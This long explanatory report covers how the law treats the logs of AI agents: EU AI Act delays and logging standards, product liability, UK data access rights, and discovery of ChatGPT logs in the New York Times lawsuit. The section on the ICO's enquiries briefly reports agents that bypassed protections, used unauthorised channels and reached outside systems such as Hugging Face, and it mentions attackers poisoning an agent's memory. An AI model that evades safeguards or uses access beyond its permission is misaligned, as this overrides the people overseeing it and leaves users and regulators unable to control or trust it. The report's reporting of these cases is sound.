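The rules for systems on the Annex III list were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July 2026, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July and postponed the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it postponed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

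The European Union gives two main reasons in the regulation's preamble: the technical standards and guidance were late, and so was the setting up of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Together, these delays threatened to raise companies' costs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

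The Commission wanted the rules to start once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or at a final deadline if that came first. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies know when to be ready, but Paul, Weiss points out that the dates will apply whether or not the standards exist by then.

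In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing core protections while AI was developing so quickly. European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, opposed the wider package as a retreat from fundamental rights.

The official reasons for the delay are weaker for logging than for some other requirements. A provider may well need a standard to know how accurate a medical system must be, but it doesn't need one to store an existing log for six months or show it to an authority. The Omnibus could have let those duties start on time, but it postponed them along with the other requirements.

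The Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. If at least one unit was sold before that date, this exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. A credit-scoring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore operate for years without the logging that Article 12 requires, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

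Agents change often, so many may lose this exemption quickly. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines this partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the rules. That definition is hard to apply to an older system that never had to undergo the assessment. A lender that replaces the agent's underlying model would struggle to argue that the design is unchanged, but the point could be disputed.

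### What the logging standards would add

Article 12 leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The two most important drafts are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the drafts' requirements as of December 2025.

The international draft calls for logging during routine operation, when automated monitoring checks the system, and when a person intervenes. The log should record errors, their severity and what happened next, such as a retry, a warning to the user or a handover to a person. It should also include time stamps, identifiers for the components involved and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The company must decide who can read, write or delete entries. It may give outsiders access only if they have permission and can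 keep the logs secure and delete logs they no longer need.

The European draft refers to the international one and links it to the Act. It requires providers to use their risk management to identify which events to log. These include changes inside the system, such as falling performance, and changes outside it, such as a new group of users. The draft also covers the events deployers need for monitoring and what the instructions should explain about logging.

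For an agent, the most useful of these requirements is probably logging human intervention, since it could capture an approval or a refusal. The emphasis on errors is less helpful, because if an agent pays the wrong roofer and the bank accepts the payment, no component has failed and there may be no error code to record. The international draft also contains only a sample data structure, so it wouldn't give agent logs the common format they lack.

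Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. An earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), gives 10 February as the date voting on it closed. The European standard was still at the earlier stage at which national bodies collect comments. The only harmonised standard that the European Parliament listed as published in October was a different one.

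A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Smith explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, while the European standard supplies the mapping to the Act on which this presumption rests. A provider that adopted only ISO/IEC 24970 might keep excellent logs but would still have to demonstrate that they satisfy Article 12.

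### How an injured person can get the evidence

Someone harmed by an AI system may be able to obtain its log by suing under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules unless its provider substantially modifies it after that date.

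Suppose Maria asks a newly released agent to free up space in her online storage, and it deletes thirty years of family photographs. Under Article 9 of the directive, she must first give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her instruction and the empty folder might be enough. The court must then require the provider to disclose the relevant evidence it has, which could include the tool call that deleted the photographs. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The provider can also ask for evidence from Maria.

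Under Article 10, she must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but this burden is eased in several situations. The court presumes that the product was defective if the provider fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm she suffered. The directive's preamble gives a missing logging function as an example of such a breach. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

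The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would help with Maria's photographs but not with $5,000 that her agent sent to the wrong person. A borrower rejected by a faulty scoring agent couldn't use the directive either, even to obtain the log that the AI Act requires in her case. Maria can ask a court for her agent's log, but the AI Act probably didn't require anyone to keep one.

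A log may not last as long as the right to sue. Maria generally has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, and the directive sets no retention period of its own. If the provider has lawfully deleted the log, a court might not treat its absence as a failure to disclose. Maria would then have to argue that the case had become excessively difficult to prove.

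Article 9 also applies only to the parties to the lawsuit. Maria could sue the agent's manufacturer and sometimes others in the supply chain, but if her email company holds the decisive record, she would need some other rule of national procedure to get it. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order deployers as well as providers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025. Maria would do best to complain as soon as she notices the photographs are gone, and to ask the provider in writing to preserve the log.

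## UK data protection law: what users can ask to see

Data protection law gives Maria a right to read the records that the US securities rules and the AI Act require, although neither of those gives her that right itself. She has it because data protection law covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identifiable living person. A log entry showing that an agent sold £5,000 of Maria's fund is her personal data, whatever the company's reason for writing it.

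Suppose Maria lives in the UK. Her rights come mainly from the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Parliament amended both UK laws in 2025. People in the EU have largely the same rights under the original regulation.

### Who has to answer her

Most of these rights apply against a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes controllers as the "main decision makers". A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. Organisations that decide together why and how to use the data are joint controllers. The ICO says they must set out who is responsible for what, though they needn't share responsibility equally.

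Maria has no duties under the UK GDPR because it exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption doesn't extend to the companies whose tools she uses. Her agent's provider is very probably the controller of the log, because it chose to take screenshots and decided how long to keep them and which of its staff may look at them. The provider might argue that it is a processor because it only follows her instructions. That is partly true of the errand, since she chose the roofer and the amount.

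The adviser's firm is the controller when it uses an agent to answer clients, and the company supplying the agent is normally its processor. If the supplier also uses the conversations to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that purpose. The broker, the email company and the roofer are each controllers of their own records. A merchant that only receives an order isn't responsible for the log of the agent that placed it. However, a shop and a provider that ran a checkout together and pooled the customer data could be joint controllers.

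These roles are less clear when agents from several companies share a task. The ICO lists the difficulty of assigning them as one of the new risks that agents bring.

### How each right applies to a log

The right of access entitles Maria to a copy of her personal data and to be told its purposes, recipients, source and planned retention period. It covers whatever the controller holds about her, including a draft reply that the adviser's agent discarded. But it doesn't oblige anyone to have kept a log. The 2018 Act explicitly requires police forces and other law-enforcement bodies to keep logs, but companies have no equivalent duty.

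The controller must normally answer within a month, free of charge, and can take two more months over a complex request. Since the 2025 amendments, it only has to make a "reasonable and proportionate" search. This limit could matter a good deal for agents. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI, the regulator warns that complicated flows of information could make it increasingly difficult to find what a system holds about one user.

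Maria can also have inaccurate data corrected. If the adviser's file still lists her as working, she can make the firm change it, which would stop its agent from repeating the mistake. Correcting an agent's memory may be harder. The ICO says this could involve anything from resetting some preferences to changing the model itself.

Portability is the right to receive data in a machine-readable form and take it to another company. It applies only to automated processing that relies on consent or a contract, and only to data the user has provided. Under the ICO's general guidance, this includes a person's observed activity but not what a company infers from it. Maria could therefore move her instructions and probably her purchase history to a new agent, but not the old agent's inference that she worries about money.

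The right to erasure has more exceptions. She can ask the provider to delete data it no longer needs, but the provider can refuse if it needs the data to defend a legal claim or if the law requires it to keep them. A court may also order the provider to preserve the data. Deleting the provider's copy does not delete the broker's record of the sale or the roofer's copy of the email. If the provider erases the data, it must tell the companies it disclosed them to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

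The rules on automated decisions apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and no human is meaningfully involved. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* notes that the 2025 Act relaxed some of the restrictions. Organisations may now make many such decisions that the old law prohibited, although tighter limits remain where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell the person about the decision, let her contest it and provide human intervention if she asks.

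These protections would apply if a lender's agent refused Maria a loan without anyone reviewing the application. They are poorly suited to her own agent, because it acts for her and the provider can say that a human made the decision when she taps "approve" before a sale. It is unsettled whether tapping a prompt she hardly read counts as meaningful involvement.

None of these rights would stop a payment in progress. Maria can object to the use of her data or withdraw her consent, but doing so can't replace a stop button, because the controller has a month to reply.

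### Maria's access request

A month after the repair, Maria thinks the agent sold more of her fund than she approved. She writes to all five organisations involved.

| Maria asks | What she could obtain | What she might not get |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent's provider | Her instructions, the recorded approvals, tool calls about her, surviving screenshots, and anything the agent remembered about her | Some information about other people; anything it has already deleted |
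| Her email company | Its record of when the agent opened her mailbox | Details that would help someone evade its security |
| The broker | The order, the price, and the credential that placed it | Parts of its fraud checks |
| The adviser's firm | Both agents' messages, her client file, and surviving drafts that discuss her | The standing instructions to its agent; legal advice |
| The roofer | His emails to her, the invoice, and the record of payment | Information about his other customers |

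Users may not be able to see an agent's standing instructions, which is a serious gap. If the adviser's firm had told its agent to recommend the firm's own funds first, that instruction probably wouldn't be Maria's personal data, because it would apply to every client without identifying any of them. She would be entitled to meaningful information about the agent's logic if it had taken a significant decision about her without human involvement, but telling her that a sale "fits your plan" might not count as a decision.

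A controller may withhold information that identifies someone else unless that person consents or it is reasonable to disclose the information without consent. Most emails in Maria's mailbox pose little difficulty, since she has already received them and can open them herself. The provider would have little reason, for example, to black out a neighbour's name in a message the neighbour sent her.

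But suppose the agent checked the roofer's reputation and found a court judgment against him and a former customer's post about his drinking. Maria never saw either page. The provider would have to weigh her interest in knowing why the agent chose him against the roofer's and the customer's privacy, and it might give her the agent's conclusion without the judgment or the post. Those two passages would not entitle it to withhold the rest of the log.

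The roofer also has a right of access, because the provider holds information about him and the household exemption covers Maria but not the provider. But he may not know that an agent looked him up, or which company runs it, so he may be unable to use that right. The ICO calls processing that people don't know about "invisible processing".

The provider may also withhold legal advice, and it may withhold notes on how it plans to negotiate with Maria if disclosing them would harm its position. Once she has requested her data, the provider commits an offence if it destroys or conceals any of it to stop her seeing it, but it has a defence if the deletion would have happened anyway. A provider that routinely deletes screenshots after 30 days might have none left when Maria writes. She should request access before she asks anyone to erase data.

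Her son can make these requests for her if his power of attorney authorises him to. Concern about her money does not by itself give him a right to see her log.

Even a full reply may be weak evidence. Maria has a right to a copy of the data, not the original files, and she couldn't tell whether the provider had left an entry out. Asking several controllers partly solves this, because the broker's reply might show two sales where the provider's shows one.

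### The ICO's early thinking on agents

The ICO's January report is its fullest published discussion of these problems, but it isn't guidance. In the closing chapter, *Next steps*, the ICO describes the contents as "early-stage thinking on speculative opportunities and risks" and says readers shouldn't take the report as an explanation of regulatory expectations. Some passages, however, restate existing legal requirements, which companies must still meet.

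The principle of purpose limitation requires a clear purpose for collecting and using data. With a general-purpose agent, companies are tempted to define that purpose so broadly that it covers anything a user might ask. On data minimisation, the ICO says organisations shouldn't let an agent access information just because it might be useful later. By that reasoning, Maria's agent should search her mailbox for the roofer's invoice without reading the rest of it. Some companies and experts the ICO consulted preferred wider access, arguing that agents learn and perform better with more context.

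The report describes controls that could help. A user might let an agent spend up to a set amount and require it to ask permission to spend more. Companies could mask personal details, restrict which databases an agent can use, or let people watch it navigate a browser. The ICO also suggests that organisations may need a separate system to read an agent's logs and intervene. It doubts that firms will be able to monitor a growing number of agents, particularly those that exist only for a single task.

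The law requires appropriate security for personal data. The report warns that attackers could distort an agent's goals or plant false data in its memory. The ICO doesn't think ordinary users should have to manage these risks, and puts much of the responsibility on suppliers to govern their systems properly before selling them.

### From enquiries to a binding code

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that, after two years of scrutiny, ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the changes include clearer information and stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies make the changes they promised.

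The ICO had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels, and some had reached outside systems such as the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These enquiries are not findings that anyone broke the law, and Stan distinguishes them from the ICO's formal investigation of xAI's chatbot Grok, which was still under way.

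The same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document that sets out how the regulator interprets existing law on six themes. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports 30 requests for evidence. The ICO asked about tamper-evident logs that identify both the agent and its actions, summaries after each task, and audit trails showing whose data an agent used. It also asked what developers should tell deployers so that they can determine who is the controller and who is the processor.

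The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The law firm Ashurst expects the code to raise the standard for compliance and possibly to carry weight as evidence in enforcement. Until the code exists, a company that keeps no post-task summaries isn't in breach merely because the ICO asked about them.

The ICO also works on agents through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which it forms with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from March, says that existing law covers agents and recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for human approval. It says it isn't regulatory policy. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, covers how existing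 rules apply to personal agents and how the regulators will work together.

In November, the regulators wrote to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). They complained that some firms had engaged early but others had not been consistently open with every relevant regulator (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Eight days later, Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. The CMA (2026) responded that consumer law applies to Muse as it does to any other product, so its terms must be fair and its descriptions must not mislead.

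Companies can use these statements to judge what regulators are likely to investigate. Maria can't enforce the statements, but she can enforce her rights under the UK GDPR. If the provider ignores her request, she can complain to the ICO or ask a court to order compliance, and she can claim compensation for harm, including distress. The ICO can order a company to comply and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is unlikely to fine a company over one ignored request, so a court order may be more useful to Maria, if she can afford to seek one.

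### Can a company minimise data and still keep an audit trail?

Under Article 5 of the UK GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, and companies mustn't keep them in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Investigators would like a record of everything an agent read, because they can't predict which detail will matter, but a provider would struggle to justify storing every screenshot in case a dispute arises.

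But the requirement that data be adequate counts against keeping too little. Controllers must also be able to demonstrate that they comply with the law, which would be very hard if an agent could spend a customer's savings without leaving a record of her approvals. The DRCF's foresight paper says that ICO rules "require traceable logs". The UK GDPR does not explicitly contain such a general requirement, so this is best read as an interpretation of the duty to demonstrate compliance. Either way, some logging is lawful and often necessary, and the disagreement is over how much detail to keep.

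Short retention periods remove much of the conflict. A provider could delete screenshots after a month but keep Maria's instruction, her approval, the payee and the amount for six years, which is how long people in England usually have to sue for breach of contract. People who discover the harm late would then have less evidence. If Maria's son notices a year later that the agent misread an invoice, the log will show what the agent paid but not what was on the screen.

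A company can redact the doctor's letter and the neighbours' names from the log while keeping the sequence of actions. The log could record that the agent opened a particular message without copying its text, and Maria could look up the original if she still had it. This works well for investigating a payment to the wrong person, but not a leak like the one in the *AgentTell* experiment, because the investigator would need the text that the company had removed.

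A company could also give each reader a separate view, as Shi and DiFranzo suggest, so that Maria's son might see payments but not medical letters. This wouldn't satisfy data minimisation by itself, since the company would still hold everything. The company could later use the full record to train its models only if that use had a lawful basis and was compatible with the original purpose.

For ordinary errands, the three measures together greatly weaken the objection. A provider rarely needs a picture of Maria's whole inbox to show that she approved a payment. The conflict remains when the evidence of harm is in what the agent read. A company then has to accept either a more intrusive log or some disputes that nobody can resolve.

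Maria could keep the fuller record herself. If the provider let her download it promptly, she could store it for as long as she liked under the household exemption, and the provider could delete its own copy sooner. She would have to keep it secure, and anyone she later accused could ask whether she had edited it.

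## The ChatGPT logs lawsuit: retention, deletion and access by courts

Data protection law lets Maria see a provider's records about her. In a US lawsuit, a company she has never dealt with may also be able to see them through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The biggest discovery dispute over AI logs arose after The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. Other news publishers and a group of authors have made similar claims, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling them together. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT sometimes repeats their articles word for word, and any evidence of this would be in the user conversations that OpenAI stores.

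The dispute concerns chats, but the same discovery rules would apply to the log of an agent's actions.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting conversations they might need as evidence. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages discovery in the case, refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI had still not said whether it would by 13 May 2025, so Wang's *Order* of that day required it to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

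The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, saying the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. In her *Order* of 16 May 2025, Wang replied that the deleted chats might differ from the rest. She gave the example of a user who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, then heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did that, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying.

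Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

That inference was weak, since people also delete chats about their health, their marriages and their employers. A better reason for the order is that deleted chats couldn't be recovered, while OpenAI could delete saved ones later if they proved useless. The burden fell on users, who had no say. Some tried to join the case to protect their data, but Wang turned them down because they weren't parties to it, according to TechRound, a British technology news site.

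OpenAI told users in June 2025 that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with most businesses that connected their own software to its models. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI stores nothing. Someone like Maria therefore could not rely on OpenAI's promises about deletion, although large organisations still could.

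OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It had also preserved data linked to more than 90 web domains that the publishers had flagged, and the publishers could ask it to add others. If a British user deleted a chat that July, relying on her right to erasure, OpenAI may have kept it until the autumn.

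### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI said it couldn't simply search them all, because it compresses old conversations and would have to unpack billions of them to find every mention of The New York Times. So the two sides negotiated over a sample. In May 2025, the publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

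The sample covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business and education accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It also left out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it could not be used to test Wang's theory about people who delete the evidence.

In October the parties disputed what they had agreed to. The publishers expected the whole sample, but OpenAI said it had always meant to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to their articles. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after de-identifying them, which means removing or masking details that identify people.

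In an objection filed with Stein on 24 November 2025, OpenAI argued that Wang had not weighed the small number of relevant conversations in the sample against the privacy of everyone else in it, although the federal rules require discovery to be proportionate. The publishers themselves had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant to their requests, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample.

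It relied on two earlier cases. In one, an appeals court had stopped the SEC from obtaining thousands of wiretapped calls before they were narrowed to the relevant ones. In the other, plaintiffs suing the weight-loss company Noom had asked for its automated coach's chat logs, and the judge made the plaintiffs use search terms so that they wouldn't read about 2,500 other users' anxieties over food.

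Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to the law firm Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), he accepted her view that even conversations that reproduce no articles could be relevant to fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Fair use depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original. Another law firm, Jones Walker, explains that logs of all kinds of queries could help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with news articles or replace them.

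Stein said that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, whereas the people on the wiretaps hadn't known anyone was recording them. He found three privacy safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order restricting who could see the material. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that Wang "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

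The fair use argument is a good reason to examine some unrelated chats, but a weaker reason to hand over nearly 20 million. A random sample of several thousand would show fairly well how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. The full sample is useful mainly for finding the few hundred conversations that repeat an article. OpenAI could have searched for those itself, although a keyword search might miss close paraphrases and the publishers would have had to trust the defendant's search.

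### Another 88 million

Two months later, on 9 March 2026, the publishers obtained a further order for logs that OpenAI had not originally offered. Wang told the company to produce two sets, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to de-identify them (order quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered".

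The logs predate a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are therefore better evidence of how the original product behaved than later logs, which would contain what the filter let through.

Wang also criticised the testimony of Vinnie Monaco, the employee OpenAI chose to answer questions on its behalf. She found he was not properly prepared and that the objections and his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

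On 9 July the publishers asked the court for penalties against OpenAI, including payment of their legal fees (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). By their account, when they questioned Monaco again, he revealed that OpenAI had owned the two sets since before the lawsuit and had already searched them while building its filter.

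The publishers want a formal finding that the deleted logs could have contained many copies of their articles, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026). OpenAI called the accusation of hiding evidence false and said the publishers were seeking irrelevant private conversations.

Whoever is right, the publishers could ask only for logs they knew about, and they had to rely on OpenAI to tell them what existed and how hard it was to search. Maria would face the same problem in a dispute with her agent's provider, but without the legal budget of the Times, which has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies.

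As of early November, Stein had not decided whether OpenAI's training was fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a chronology that runs to 30 October, says that the company has complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations. It lists no decision on the July request for penalties, but it mostly lists rulings in OpenAI's favor, so it may omit a decision against the company.

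### De-identification and protective orders

De-identification software looks for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details, and deletes them or replaces them with neutral labels. The process is slow at this scale. OpenAI started in August 2025 and said in its letter of 14 November that it would not finish until the end of the month.

Removing names doesn't always hide who someone is. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI cited this example against the newspaper in its objection. An opinion piece, *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, argues that with a little work someone could link much of almost any large "anonymised" dataset back to individuals.

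A protective order instead limits who may read the evidence and what they may do with it, and the judge can punish anyone who breaks its terms. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. These limits are an important difference from AOL, which put its data on the open internet. But a protective order can't prevent a theft, and the risk grows with each new group of readers, such as the authors in the related case, to whom Wang ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations.

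Heavy de-identification can also ruin the evidence. The publishers complain that OpenAI made about 19 billion automatic redactions in the sample, leaving it almost unusable. If that figure is right, each conversation has about 950 redactions on average. OpenAI is also the defendant, and the publishers can't see what it redacted.

### Why an agent's records may be harder to anonymise

The judges considered only chats. An agent's records would probably be harder to de-identify, but this is an inference from how agents work, not a finding in the case. Suppose a court ordered Maria's provider to produce a sample that included her roof repair.

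| Record | What software could mask | What might still identify her |
|---|---|---|
| Her chat with the agent | Her name and address | Her age, her son's power of attorney and the damaged roof, taken together |
| Emails the agent opened | Addresses and signatures | A neighbour's account of an event that other people remember |
| A screenshot of her brokerage page | Her name, if the software reads the image correctly | Her exact balance and holdings |
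| The payment | The payee and account numbers | The amount and the time, which the roofer's bank also has |

The payment is a particular problem because anyone who has the roofer's bank records could use the amount, payee and time to find Maria, but if those details are masked, no one can tell from the log whether the agent paid the right person.

Stein's main argument on privacy also fits an agent's records less well. Maria chose to give the provider her instructions, but the neighbour who emailed her didn't choose to give it anything. OpenAI wrote in its November letter that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). OpenAI meant this as a comparison, but a provider whose agents read customers' mail could hold copies of those messages itself.

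### What providers promise to delete

When a user deletes a chat, it usually disappears from view at once, but the provider keeps it on its servers for a set period before erasing it. OpenAI normally keeps deleted ChatGPT chats for 30 days, and the period for its agent, since withdrawn, was up to 90. Under Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, the company would keep chats for up to five years if the user let it train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. These policies make exceptions for legal obligations, so Wang's order could override OpenAI's.

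Zero data retention contracts go further, because the provider stores neither the request nor the answer. Providers offer them mainly to businesses that connect their own software to a model, often after an approval process. Providers generally reserve the right to keep material when the law requires it or when they need it to investigate abuse. Some features don't qualify because they have to store data. For example, an agent that works on a task for hours has to save its progress.

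The promise binds only the provider. If Maria's adviser had such a contract, the securities rules would still require the firm to keep its agent's messages to clients. The firm would need to capture them itself because the provider would have no copy.

Zero retention does not fully protect data from a court either. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start saving data about its users' activity that had existed only in its servers' temporary memory. No AI provider appears to have received an order like that, and Wang's order did not cover OpenAI's zero-retention customers.

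### Are conversations with an AI privileged?

Parties to a lawsuit can't obtain some evidence in discovery, even if it is relevant. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same Manhattan court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied to a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out possible defences and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose conversations to the authorities.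 The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude.

The same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, ruling that a woman suing without a lawyer didn't have to hand over her work with ChatGPT. The judge treated that work as her own preparation for the case, and the chatbot as a tool rather than a person she had shared it with.

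The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. A client can lose attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with almost any outsider, but usually loses work-product protection only by letting the material reach an opponent. Warner was also representing herself, while Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked for the work. Neither ruling binds other courts.

If Maria asks her agent, before hiring a lawyer, whether she can sue the adviser's firm, the firm may be able to obtain the conversation, including her doubts about her own memory. She would be safer asking a lawyer first and using the agent only as the lawyer directs. It is less clear whether the firm could obtain an email from that lawyer if her agent opened it while looking for an invoice. Maria gave the agent access to her mailbox, but she didn't mean to share the lawyer's advice with the provider.

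Lawyers have their own duty of confidentiality, and in 2024 the American Bar Association advised them to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. A business contract that bars training and disclosure would address part of Rakoff's reasoning, but the software still wouldn't be a lawyer.

Other fiduciaries have less protection. What an investment adviser tells a client isn't privileged, because the adviser isn't acting as the client's lawyer, and using an agent doesn't change that. The same reasoning could help Maria against her son. If he asked a chatbot whether his power of attorney let him move her savings into his own account, *Heppner* suggests she could use the conversation against him.

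### Keeping less, and losing evidence

The lawsuit gives companies a strong reason to store less. OpenAI had to hand over conversations because it had stored them, despite its promises to users. Companies may generally delete data under an ordinary policy until they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After that, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) allows a court to penalise a company that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic data. The harshest penalties require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. A provider that keeps good logs may face years of argument about them, and it would take little risk under this rule by never creating them.

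That incentive benefits users when strangers want the logs. The newspapers' case is about how ChatGPT behaves across millions of conversations, and almost everyone whose conversations are in the sample gains nothing from being included. Shorter retention would have protected those users but left the newspapers with less evidence.

Maria's dispute is different because she wants only her own log and can consent to its use. Most of the private information in it is hers. If her provider had kept nothing, she could not show that she approved a sale of $5,000 and no more, and the provider would benefit from the missing record. Her neighbours' emails still deserve protection, but a court can redact a few messages in one log much more carefully than software can redact 20 million logs.

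The case for keeping less is therefore strongest for the bulk archives that providers keep for their own purposes, such as training and product research. The two sets that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce in March were apparently of this kind. The case is weakest for records of a user's instructions, her approvals and the agent's payments, which a provider could store separately and release only for a dispute involving that user. A court could still order the provider to produce these records in someone else's lawsuit, but they would reveal far less about her life than a full set of chats and screenshots.

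## Executors, guardians and attorneys: the US uniform law on digital assets

In a dispute over her own agent, Maria can ask for her log and consent to its use in court. If she has a stroke and loses capacity, the legal ability to make her own decisions, her son will have to do this for her. If she lives in the United States, his rights would probably come from her state's version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015). The commission, made up of lawyers appointed by the states, drafts model laws for state legislatures to adopt. According to The Bitcoin Family Office (2026), a financial website, 47 states and the District of Columbia have adopted this one.

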